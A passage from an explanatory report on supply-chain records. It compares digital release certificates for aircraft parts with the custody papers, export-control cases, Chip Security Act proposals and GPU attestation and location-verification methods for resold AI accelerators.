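Someone has to add up the portions to catch this before installation. A shared register could keep the total and reject any sale that would take it above 500. One company could run the register, or the industry could use a blockchain, a list of records that several parties copy and extend together. Each new entry includes a digest of the previous one, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed while the others keep their copies. The main attraction for aviation is that competing airlines, makers and brokers could share the list without any one of them controlling it.

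Blockchain remains a proposal or an option in the documents that govern this work. SAE International's *SAE AIR7123* offers guidance on using a blockchain for digital release certificates but doesn't standardize the process. SAE doesn't intend regulators to accept it as a way to record a certificate's data, so a company that followed it would still have to satisfy the regulator in some other way. Boeing calls its certificate's format "blockchain-ready", but neither Boeing nor Aviation Week reports that anybody put the battery's certificate on a blockchain. The shipment didn't need one, because it involved one battery, one seller and one buyer.

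A blockchain would also preserve any errors in what people enter. If a broker registered 500 worn seals as new, they would stay listed as new. It also couldn't count seals that a broker sells to a customer who doesn't consult it.

### Why most certificates stayed on paper

The Coalition found that most release certificates were still on paper in 2024, although by its account the FAA had allowed electronic ones since 2009. FAA (2008) already included guidance on exchanging the form electronically, and a later version, FAA's *Procedures for Completion and Use of the Authorized Release Certificate* (2016), had a chapter on it.

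The lack of a standard format doesn't explain the delay either. *Spec 2000* (2019), from the US airlines' trade association A4A, has a chapter on exchanging Form 8130-3 and EASA Form 1 electronically. A4A says American, European and Canadian regulators have referred to it as an approved method, and lists that edition of the chapter as free. Boeing and Aviation Week don't state whether the battery's certificate followed it.

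A bigger obstacle is that both the sender and the receiver have to take part for an electronic certificate to work. Under the older FAA procedures, which Sofema Online's *Use and purpose of Electronic FAA 8130-3* summarizes, the system was voluntary, both parties had to comply with it, and the sender went back to paper if the receiver couldn't accept an electronic form. A repair shop with forty customers, only two of whom could receive electronic forms, would have had to buy the software, train its staff and keep printing forms for the other thirty-eight. The shop would bear these costs, while much of the benefit would go to later buyers who might otherwise accept a forgery in the shop's name.

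Authorization takes time as well. An American repair station needs an FAA approval known as OpSpec A025 to use an electronic record-keeping system. Boeing has nine repair centers, and each needs its own approval. In October 2025 Boeing planned to add wheels and brakes at Davie "soon" and to bring in the other eight centers as the approvals arrived. It said the project was still a pilot. Southwest said it would adopt the method as Boeing and other suppliers became able to use it.

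Large companies can connect such a system to the software they already run. Koszarek expects smaller suppliers to want a service where they can log in, write a certificate and send it. Aeroxchange intends to offer one. He also expects electronic certificates to exist alongside paper for some time.

While buyers still accept paper certificates, a forger doesn't have to break a digital signature. Suppose half of all makers signed their certificates digitally. Another fraudulent dealer like AOG could send a scanned form and explain that the maker's system was down, or that the parts came from old stock. Digital signatures would protect the buyer only if the buyer knew that a particular maker had issued only digitally signed certificates since a given date. A paper form with a later date would then be suspicious. Parts that left the factory before that date can sit in warehouses for years, and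 their certificates will remain as easy to forge as they were in 2019.

The replicas create a similar risk. The FAA lets people make PDF or paper copies from a valid electronic form, and these may look somewhat different from the printed version. A replica is convenient for a mechanic to read, but an inspector who checks only the replica is again judging a document by its appearance, so the software has to check the original packet.

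### What had changed by late 2026

The Coalition published a progress report on September 25, 2025, at the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air transport. It covers the five short-term recommendations, which the Coalition designed for implementation within two years, and includes a survey. GE Aerospace gives these results:

| Subject | Share of respondents |
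|---|---|
| Use suppliers that meet voluntary accreditation standards | 90% |
| Have strengthened training or are doing so | Nearly 90% |
| Have taken action to move toward digital certificates and other digital tools for verifying documents | 70% |
| Intend to take such action in the coming years | 30% |

Coalition members and others in the industry answered the survey about themselves. The last two rows add up to 100%, so no respondent said it had no plans. That would be surprising in a cross-section of an industry that still ran mostly on paper a year earlier, and it suggests that the survey mainly reached companies that were already interested. GE's announcement doesn't give the number of respondents.

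Companies that had "taken action to move toward" digital tools may also have done very little. A company could have counted itself in the 70% for joining a working group or buying software that reads scanned forms. Boeing announced the first shipment with a digital Form 8130-3 more than two weeks after the survey came out. The accreditation figure is more concrete, but AOG was accredited too. What accreditors do matters more. The Coalition reports that they are checking companies' competence as well as their records, and that efforts are underway to share warnings about possible counterfeits between accreditors and installers.

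On the same day as the survey, the FAA issued rewritten instructions for Form 8130-3, which took effect 60 days later. They replaced the separate chapter on electronic use with a short statement that people may fill out and sign the form electronically, and a reference to the FAA's general circular on electronic signatures and records. This is simpler for issuers, who can treat a signed release certificate like any other electronic record. But the instructions are guidance that, by their own terms, don't bind the public, and paper remains just as acceptable as before. The change also applies only to new parts, not to repaired ones such as Boeing's battery.

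The instructions also keep some conventions from paper forms. The blocks must keep their original positions and wording, even though a computer reading a data packet doesn't need the layout. The issuer may not deliver the form to the end user before the part has shipped, even though it could send an electronic certificate almost instantly. This rule is useful because forgers want certificates that have no part attached.

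Representatives Knott and Scholten sponsored the *Aviation Supply Chain Safety and Security Digitization Act of 2025*, which the House passed on March 24, 2026. Scholten's office argues that certificates are easy to forge because the FAA's documentation isn't digitized. After the vote, Knott wrote that a system requiring paper is too easily exploited and urged the Senate to pass the bill. They are right that paper is easy to forge, but the FAA hasn't required it for well over a decade.

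The bill is more modest than its sponsors' statements. It would have the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, study what keeps manufacturers, repair stations, airlines, leasing companies and brokers from using digital certificates. It wouldn't change any FAA rule or require anyone to issue one. Including brokers is useful because an airline can't check a maker's digital signature if the broker between them passes on only a printout.

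## The paper trail of a resold AI accelerator

No regulator has created a release certificate for AI accelerators. The small cloud company that wants to buy the broker's eight used H100s has to rely on commercial and export papers, which other companies wrote for their own purposes and mostly do not share.

### Who holds the papers

Suppose a server builder fitted these eight chips into one server in 2023 and sold it to a large cloud company. The cloud company ran it for three years and sold it to the broker. By then the server would have left roughly these records behind:

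| Record | Who usually keeps it | What it can show | Can the second buyer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Each seller and buyer | Who sold the server to whom, and when | Normally only the broker's own |
| Serial number labels | Attached to the server, its boards and its box | Which unit this is supposed to be | Yes, by inspecting the goods |
| Warranty record | The server builder or Nvidia | Whether any coverage is left | Only if the company answers a query |
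| Repair record | The repair shop and the owner who paid | Faults found and parts replaced | Only if an earlier owner passes it on |
| Operating logs | The cloud company | Hours, load, temperatures, errors | Only if the cloud company passes them on |
| Export declaration and license | The exporter and the US government | The goods, the destination and the recipient | No, unless the exporter shares them |
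| End-user statement | The seller, and sometimes the US government | Who would use the server, and for what | No |
| Audit report | The seller | What its auditors found at the customer's site | No |

The cloud company's invoice to the broker would help most in establishing custody. But a broker has an honest reason to hide it, since a customer who learns the supplier's name can skip the broker next time. A refusal to show the invoice is therefore only weak evidence of theft.

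The operating logs are the closest equivalent to a turbine disk's log, but no rule requires the cloud company to keep them or hand them over. In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Such data could serve as a usage history if owners passed it on with the chips.

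Export papers are harder still for a second buyer to use. An older Department of Justice court filing describes the main ones. Exporters file an electronic declaration with the government, and for some shipments the exporter, shipper or freight forwarder has also had to send the Commerce Department a form naming the end user and end use. A Commerce agent explained in an affidavit, which the Department of Justice filed in November 2025, that whether a sale needs a license depends on the type of item, the destination, the end user and the end use. The answer can therefore change each time somebody sells the server.

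If a Malaysian company lawfully imports the server and resells it to a buyer in Shenzhen without a license, the exporter's papers are still accurate. The only trace is the missing license, which nobody will notice unless they know about the second sale.

A release certificate covers work a repair shop has already done, while an end-user statement describes what a buyer intends to do with the goods. A seller can't check that intention on the day of the sale, so the seller or the government has to visit later and look for the servers.

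### Papers matter less when the chip still runs

Used accelerators sell at a discount to new ones on open marketplaces such as Compute Exchange and Nodestream, but controlled chips are also sold in places where they shouldn't be. Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a New York Times report of vendors openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that smuggling usually starts with a distributor or shell company in a third country that has imported the chips legally. Somebody then relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. He said a shipment can be a handful of GPUs or 10,000.

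Smuggled machines sell at a premium in China, so an American owner who is offered more for a machine than it costs new has reason to wonder where the buyer plans to send it.

Sellers take care of a turbine disk's records because the disk is nearly worthless without them, but an H100 still runs without papers. A buyer in Shenzhen who gets no records loses the warranty and perhaps some confidence about how worn the chip is, and has good reason not to want a document that lists its previous owners. Even in the open market, a buyer who can test the chips may accept them without a history if they are discounted.

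### What the Pentagon asks for

The Defense Department requires traceability for electronic parts through two contract clauses. The clauses define electronic parts to include integrated circuits and circuit assemblies, so an H100 and the board that carries it would both count.

The first clause, *252.246-7008 Sources of Electronic Parts* (2023), requires contractors to buy parts that are in production or in stock from the original manufacturer, a supplier the manufacturer has authorized, or one that buys exclusively from those two. If none of them has a part, the contractor may approve another supplier after applying recognized standards for inspecting, testing and authenticating parts. The contractor is then responsible for the parts' authenticity, and the government can review its choice of supplier.

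A contractor that is neither the manufacturer nor an authorized supplier must also be able to track each part from the original manufacturer until the government accepts the finished product. The clause lets the contractor base its tracking on risk, including the consequences of a part failing. If the contractor cannot trace a part back to its manufacturer, it must inspect, test and authenticate the part, keep the results and provide them on request.

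The contractor must also promptly notify the government's contracting officer in writing if it had to buy outside the permitted sources or from a subcontractor that refuses to accept the clause. It must do the same if it can't confirm that a part is unused and that the supplier hasn't mixed it with used or returned stock.

A defense contractor that wanted the broker's eight H100s would have to buy from an authorized distributor instead if one still had H100s in stock. Otherwise, it could vet and approve the broker, or buy without approving it and test the chips. Because the chips are used, it would have to notify the contracting officer in either case.

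A laboratory can compare a doubtful chip with a genuine one, so testing is a reasonable substitute for missing papers about who made it. Testing can't show how many hours the chip has run under load or which countries it has been in. The clause covers origin, and its tracking requirement ends when the government accepts the product. It requires nothing like an engine disk's log of installations and removals.

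The second clause, *252.246-7007 Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), defines "counterfeit" broadly enough to include a genuine part that somebody knowingly misrepresents, for instance by selling it as new when it is used or by giving it a false serial number, lot number or date code. Under a definition like this, a genuine but worn Safran damper with one of AOG's forged certificates would have been counterfeit.

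A contractor that suspects a part is counterfeit must report it to the contracting officer and to a data exchange shared by government and industry. It may not return the part to the seller until the part is found to be authentic. If a contractor lacks an acceptable detection system, the government may withhold payments and refuse to cover the cost of counterfeit parts.

This clause binds only contractors subject to the government's Cost Accounting Standards, mostly large ones, and the subcontractors to whom they must pass it on. The sourcing clause applies more widely, including to contracts for commercial products. But neither clause binds a cloud company that doesn't supply the Pentagon.

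### Servers that Company-1 was supposed to have

Export controls depend on the same commercial papers, and the charges over alleged diversion through Southeast Asia show how those papers can fail. Prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed the indictment in March 2026. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* is the fullest official summary, and it notes that all the facts it describes are allegations.

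The defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the American server manufacturer Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Supermicro has acknowledged that the case concerns people connected with it.

According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They had executives at a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", order servers as if the firm would use them itself. The manufacturer often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

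According to the Justice Department, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. Press reports often describe the full $2.5 billion worth as diverted, but prosecutors say only that "massive quantities" went to China overall and give no total.

When the manufacturer asked who would use the servers, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly gave it false documents naming Company-1. As the orders grew, the manufacturer's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarizes the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly helped control access during audits,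 arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-center space for the servers it was buying.

In August 2025 the manufacturer's auditors visited a warehouse that Company-1 rented. The defendants had allegedly stocked it with non-working replicas and reused some of them when the Commerce Department came to inspect in December. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker moving the labels and serial number stickers before the December inspection.

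The manufacturer had sold those servers, with those serial numbers, to Company-1, and its sales records were probably accurate. The deception was about whether the servers were still at Company-1. Company-1 or the defendants supplied nearly all the evidence that they were: the end-user documents, the leases, the labels and, allegedly, a cooperative auditor. Comparing these with one another was a weak test because the same people could make them agree, much as AOG's director could match a forged certificate to a forged shipping memo.

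Evidence from outside the group would have been harder to fake. An auditor who chose a few boxes at random and tried to start the servers would have found that the replicas didn't start. The auditor could also have asked for electricity bills. $2.5 billion buys about 5,000 servers at $500,000 each, and an eight-GPU server draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load. Running them all would take about 50 megawatts before cooling, which a power company would notice. If Company-1 had said the servers were still in their boxes, the auditor could have asked why equipment worth billions of dollars was sitting unused and losing value.

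Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea doesn't decide the case against the other two men. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

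Supermicro is not a defendant, and its chief executive says the three men deceived the company. The indictment partly supports him, since prosecutors describe the compliance team as a target of the deception. But Liaw sat on the board, and a seller's audits are least reliable when its own managers want the sale to go through.

### A list of names

Other cases also involve shipment through a third country. In one, the Department of Justice accuses a Chinese national and two US citizens of trying to obtain millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips from a California hardware company and ship them illegally to China through Thailand.

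The criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how a seller's own records can fall short, though no charges against the company have been reported. The US government became suspicious in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the next month. American agents later did an on-site check with Singaporean police.

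Yet a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites the New York Times for this and adds that the chips came either through third parties or from Nvidia itself. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department gave it permission to ship. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws.

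If the report is right, a ban on one company did little because a related company could still buy. A "no sell" list works only if the seller knows which companies are related, and it covers only the seller's own sales. A distributor that had bought the chips earlier might not know that the list had changed.

### Estimates of how many chips are diverted

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled AI chips. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide partly because no public record tracks chips after their first sale.

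Most other figures are in dollars:

| Claim | Value | Rough number of accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted through Company-1 in a few weeks of 2025 (alleged) | At least $510 million | 8,000 to 16,000 |
| Reached China in three months, according to the Financial Times | $1 billion | 16,000 to 32,000 |
| Moved through Megaspeed (claimed; the company says it obeys the law) | About $2 billion | 32,000 to 64,000 |
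| All of Company-1's purchases in 2024 and 2025 (alleged) | About $2.5 billion | 40,000 to 80,000 |

The last column is simple arithmetic that assumes a server with eight accelerators costs between $250,000, a guess for older models, and $500,000, about the price of a new B300-generation server. The count would be different if the figure of $1 billion or $2 billion reflects black-market prices or chips sold without servers. The rows may also overlap, because the same server could appear in an indictment and in a newspaper's estimate, so adding them up could count some servers twice.

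Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but in October 2026 the company told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found so far was negligible compared with the computing capacity China already has. That could be true even if the alleged sums are right, because China also makes its own chips and has bought others lawfully. But prosecutions and press reports, like the FAA's list of suspected unapproved parts, cover only the cases that someone noticed.

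### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require a check on an accelerator's location after its sale. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version.

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism with location verification in covered chips before anyone exports or re-exports them, or transfers them within a foreign country, according to The Lobby News' summary, *Chip Security Act*. The transfer provision would cover a resale from one Malaysian company to another. The department would have 180 days from enactment to set the main requirements, according to Legis1, a site that tracks legislation. The Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* says chipmakers would also have to report possible diversion, and the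 department would study further methods.

As introduced, the bill also allowed the Commerce Department to keep a record of each covered chip's location and current end user. The record would be the chip trade's closest equivalent to the shared registers that aviation has discussed, although the department would keep it for enforcement, not for buyers to use.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 on March 26, 2026 to advance the bill, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The vote came a week after prosecutors announced the charges over Company-1, and the committee approved a substitute for the original text.

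Supporters present the bill as a condition for continuing to export. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast argued that if the United States is going to sell advanced chips abroad, it needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, told members that the bill would make existing controls more effective. Transformer also says that the Commerce bureau that enforces the controls has very few resources for following goods through many companies and countries. A chip that reports its own location would save the bureau some site visits.

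The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, mainly on technical grounds, calling its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private that the company could comply. The claim rests on Foster's word, because he said they never put it in writing and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

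Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster more than the association. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence so that the Commerce Department could audit which chips they had and where. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. This shows that tracking is feasible with cooperative customers, but it is much weaker evidence that tracking would work against a customer like Company-1, which would have had strong reason to switch the tool off or never install it.

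How much the law would change depends on which methods the Commerce Department accepts. According to Infobae, the text allows site inspections, sworn statements from companies, or signals that a chip sends when it connects to a network. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes the choice as location tracking or inventory monitoring. Company-1 allegedly supplied false end-user documents and prepared a warehouse for inspectors, and it could have supplied sworn statements just as easily. If the department let exporters rely on inspections and sworn statements, they could comply using the kinds of evidence that the defendants are accused of faking. MIT Technology Review considers signals the hardest method to evade, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September that they were also the cheapest.

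Support for the Chip Security Act grew in November 2026, when Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive for 11 days after reports about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. By then the Senate's version of the annual defense authorization bill included the act and two other bills on chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

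Eastland reports, citing unnamed sources, that Senator Tim Scott agreed in early December to put all three bills in the final package, the last of the congressional leaders to do so. The sources said the bills had changed little. Congress had not yet published or passed the package, so the final wording on locations and end users wasn't public. The Act's chances were good, because Congress has passed a defense authorization bill every year for half a century.

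Even if it passes, the Act would do little for the small cloud company with its eight H100s. It would give information to the Commerce Department and the chipmakers, but the published summaries describe no way for a second buyer to look up a chip's past owners or locations. Chips already abroad would come under the rule when an owner re-exported or transferred them, and a smuggler wouldn't comply.

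The Act also wouldn't let anyone disable a chip that turned up in the wrong country. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify the license before connecting. A diverted H100 might then be unusable, and buyers in Shenzhen would start to care about its custody records.

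## An accelerator that can prove its own identity

The device key in a current data-center GPU is much harder to move to another chip than a serial number sticker. Software can use the key for attestation, in which the GPU answers a fresh challenge with a signed message identifying the chip and its firmware. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest that inspectors check serial numbers first, then switch the chip on and request an attestation to confirm its identity, because people may be able to forge serial numbers.

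### The key, the certificates and the challenge

Nvidia puts a digital certificate into each data-center GPU during manufacture, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese article based on reporting by The Register. Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View*, which covers the switches in its GB200 systems, states that only the part itself can access its private key.

A chain of certificates connects each key to Nvidia. For its switch trays, Nvidia's root key signs the key of an intermediate authority at headquarters. That authority signs keys for the manufacturing facilities, and each facility signs the certificates of the devices it makes. A GPU's chain is presumably similar. If one factory's key leaked, Nvidia could revoke it and keep the rest.

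A developer's post on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, lists the steps of an attestation on an H100-generation GPU. In outline:

1. The buyer's software picks a random number, called a nonce, that nobody has used before.
2. The driver passes the request to a processor inside the GPU, which returns a signed report with the nonce and digests of the firmware and driver.
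3. The software fetches the GPU's certificate, follows the chain up to Nvidia's root and asks whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in it.
4. The software checks the signature on the report against the GPU's certificate.
5. The software compares the digests with those of genuine Nvidia firmware.

The nonce changes with each check, so a seller can't record one good answer and replay it for every customer. The recorded answer would contain an old nonce and fail.

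The comparison in the last step depends on a list that Nvidia generates each time it builds a version of the firmware. Nvidia signs this list too, and the certificates behind the signature can also expire or be revoked. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the checking software receives a result that includes an overall pass or fail, the nonce, and the expiry date, revocation status and any reason for revocation of those certificates.

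Nvidia runs an online service that reports the current status of the device certificates. Nvidia's *API Documentation* gives the service's address and a sample command for OpenSSL, a free program, so a buyer who has a GPU's certificate can check its status directly. Nvidia might revoke a certificate because somebody had extracted the chip's key, but the service would help buyers identify stolen chips only if Nvidia also revoked certificates for theft.

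### Which chips support the check, and who can run it

Support depends on the chip's generation. Buyers are likely to meet four generations, which from oldest to newest are Ampere (the A100), Hopper (the H100 and H200), Blackwell (the B200 and B300) and Vera Rubin. Nvidia offers the easiest check through Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring tool. A small program on each server collects the signed evidence, Nvidia's remote service verifies it, and the owner sees a pass or fail on a dashboard. The check runs daily or on demand. The tool monitors Hopper chips but can attest only Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and Nvidia doesn't list Ampere among the supported generations.

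An H100 can still answer a challenge through confidential computing, a mode that hides a customer's data from whoever operates the server. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* has the operator assign the GPU to a protected virtual machine and install the driver only inside that machine. The small cloud company with eight used H100s would need a server whose main processor supports protected virtual machines and an engineer who can set one up. The A100 predates this mode. Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips* reported that Blackwell chips have more security features for attestation than the Hopper and Ampere generations, which include the H100 and A100, and that Nvidia was examining options for the older chips. The check is therefore hardest to run on A100s and H100s, the chips buyers are most likely to find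 second-hand.

Fleet Intelligence is free for owners and operators of Nvidia's data-center GPUs and for cloud tenants. A prospective buyer is none of these until the sale goes through. But Nvidia says its remote attestation service can handle anything from a single-GPU workstation to thousands of GPUs, so a small company could use that service after delivery.

Before delivery, the buyer can send the seller a nonce and ask for a signed report generated with it. This shows that the seller can reach a genuine GPU with that key today, which a report downloaded last month can't show. The GPU in the box may still be a different one, so the buyer should save the certificate, repeat the check when the goods arrive, and hold back some of the payment until the two certificates match.

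The buyer also depends on Nvidia staying in business and keeping its servers running. Intel's attestation service forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service and returns an error if that service is unavailable. A buyer with the right software can verify the signature and certificate chain independently, but needs Nvidia for current revocation data. Nvidia also collects the IP addresses of those who use its service, which would discourage anyone holding a smuggled chip from running the check.

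### What the answer leaves out

Nvidia describes attestation as proof that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic firmware. Selling the chip changes neither fact, so the signed result is the same before and after a sale. It doesn't include the owner or the sale price, so a stolen H100 would pass.

A worn chip would pass too, because hard use doesn't change the key or the firmware. Some repairs may leave no shop paperwork. Nvidia has a mechanism that repairs faulty memory channels on certain Hopper GPUs so that owners return fewer of them. An H100 could have had such a repair without leaving its data center.

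The answer also covers only one component. In the GB200 switch system, the management controller, the switch chips and several other parts each have their own key and sign their own measurements. An eight-GPU server has at least eight identities, so if somebody replaces one GPU, the other seven still pass.

The signed answer also doesn't prove where the chip is. The owner's software could report an address, but the owner controls that software. Proving location requires a separate measurement that the owner can't easily falsify.

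### Locating a chip by signal delay

A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light. Suppose a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a challenge to a chip and times the signed answer. The signal has to go there and back, so the chip can't be farther away than half the round-trip time multiplied by the signal's speed:

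*r* = ½ × *t* × *v*

If a landmark in Singapore receives the chip's reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometers. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 kilometers, an area that includes both Singapore and Shenzhen, so the delay is little help in locating it.

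*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls this one-sided evidence. A quick reply shows that a chip is near the landmark, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away, because whoever runs the server can always add delay. The burden of proof therefore has to fall on the owner. A rule might require each chip to reply to some landmark in a permitted country within a few milliseconds, and treat a slow reply as a reason to investigate. If the chip replies to several landmarks, the verifier can narrow its location to the area where the circles around them overlap, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains.

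Each millisecond the chip spends preparing its signature also adds 100 kilometers to the radius, unless the verifier knows the processing time well enough to subtract it.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers might also shorten the delay by leasing dark fiber, which is unused optical cable. Signals still could not exceed the physical limit, but they could travel faster than a verifier would estimate from ordinary internet traffic. Suppose a verifier assumes that signals cover only 100 kilometers per millisecond, because normal routes are indirect and traffic queues at routers. A chip in Shenzhen with a perfectly direct line would answer a query from Singapore in 26 milliseconds, and the verifier would place it 1,300 kilometers away, half the true distance. A verifier that uses the full speed of light in a vacuum avoids this mistake, but the circle in which the chip could be is larger.

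Two other attacks bypass the timing. Someone who controls a landmark can report any delay they like. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also notes that a thief who extracts a chip's private key can load it into another chip, which could then answer from Singapore while the original works in Shenzhen. For this reason, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends better physical protection for device keys. It also describes a version that would reveal less to the verifier, in which the chip contacts the landmark and then signs only a statement that it is in a permitted area.

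Tests on real chips suggest the method can locate a chip to within a region, but not to a building. Avellar and Grunewald report a rudimentary working prototype on H100s. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports tests on rented GPUs that located a B200 to within 79 kilometers, but a V100, a much older model, only to within 298 kilometers because the nearest trustworthy landmark was farther away. A circle with a 79-kilometer radius around a data center in Singapore includes part of Malaysia but none of China. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles, or 32 kilometers, at best.

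The software identified each rented GPU without Nvidia's device keys. It measured small differences in delay between the chip's processing blocks and used the pattern as a fingerprint. Another GPU substituted for the original didn't reproduce the pattern. This could help with chips that have no usable attestation, such as the A100. But if a broker takes the first fingerprint, a match shows only that it's the same chip the broker had.

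Location checks would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and a network of landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The main disadvantage of the checks is that they work only while a chip is installed and connected. A chip can't respond if it has failed, if its owner has unplugged it, or if it is in a crate or warehouse. A smuggler can divert a server on its way to the data center, when nobody yet expects it to respond.

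Nvidia has chosen this method, at least in outline. An Nvidia official said in December 2025 that its tool would estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as other internet services can, starting with Blackwell chips. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that overseas cloud providers would have to use the tool, but it didn't give a start date or explain how the location check works. Its technical post on the tool covers inventory, health and integrity but doesn't mention estimating location from delay. CafeF lists network delay among the data the chip signs, which fits the official's account. Since Fleet Intelligence can't attest Hopper chips, it is unclear how a provider would prove the location of its H100s.

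The tool also has political limits. China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and Nvidia says the tool only reads data and its GPUs contain no kill switch. The check therefore only provides information, which somebody still has to act on.

### An ownership log built on the device key

Attestation doesn't identify a chip's owner, but a separate log could. Each time a chip changes hands, the seller would sign an entry that names the device and the new owner and includes the digest of the previous entry for that device. A registry could store the entries, or the industry could use an append-only log, which works much like a blockchain but can have a single operator. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this type to check website certificates.

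Suppose a GPU maker delivers GPUs 1 to 8 to a server builder, who sells the finished server to a large cloud company in 2027. In 2029 GPU 3 fails, and the maker takes it back under warranty and supplies GPU 9. In 2030 the cloud company sells the server to a broker, who sells GPUs 1, 2, 4 and 5 to a small cloud company and GPUs 6 to 9 to a university. In 2034 both buyers send their chips to a recycler, who destroys them.

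The warranty swap is realistic. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, where technicians replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate, roughly one eight-GPU server in ten would have a GPU replaced within three years.

Toy digests show how the entries link together. Each company has a one-digit code, shown in brackets in the table, and 0 means the chip no longer has an owner. Writing the GPU's number, the new owner's code, the year and the previous digest in a row gives an eight-digit number. The entry's digest is the remainder when that number is divided by 97. The first entry for GPU 6 combines 6, 1, 2027 and 00, where 00 means there is no earlier entry. Dividing 61,202,700 by 97 leaves 65, which goes into the next entry.

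| GPU | Event | Signed by | New owner | Year | Previous digest | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Delivered new | Maker | Server builder (1) | 2027 | 00 | 65 |
| 6 | Sold in server | Server builder | Large cloud company (2) | 2027 | 65 | 60 |
| 6 | Sold in server | Large cloud company | Broker (3) | 2030 | 60 | 91 |
| 6 | Sold separately | Broker | University (5) | 2030 | 91 | 79 |
| 6 | Sent for scrap | University | Recycler (6) | 2034 | 79 | 09 |
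| 6 | Destroyed | Recycler | None (0) | 2034 | 09 | 68 |
| 3 | Delivered new | Maker | Server builder (1) | 2027 | 00 | 31 |
| 3 | Sold in server | Server builder | Large cloud company (2) | 2027 | 31 | 89 |
| 3 | Returned, failed | Large cloud company | Maker (8) | 2029 | 89 | 24 |
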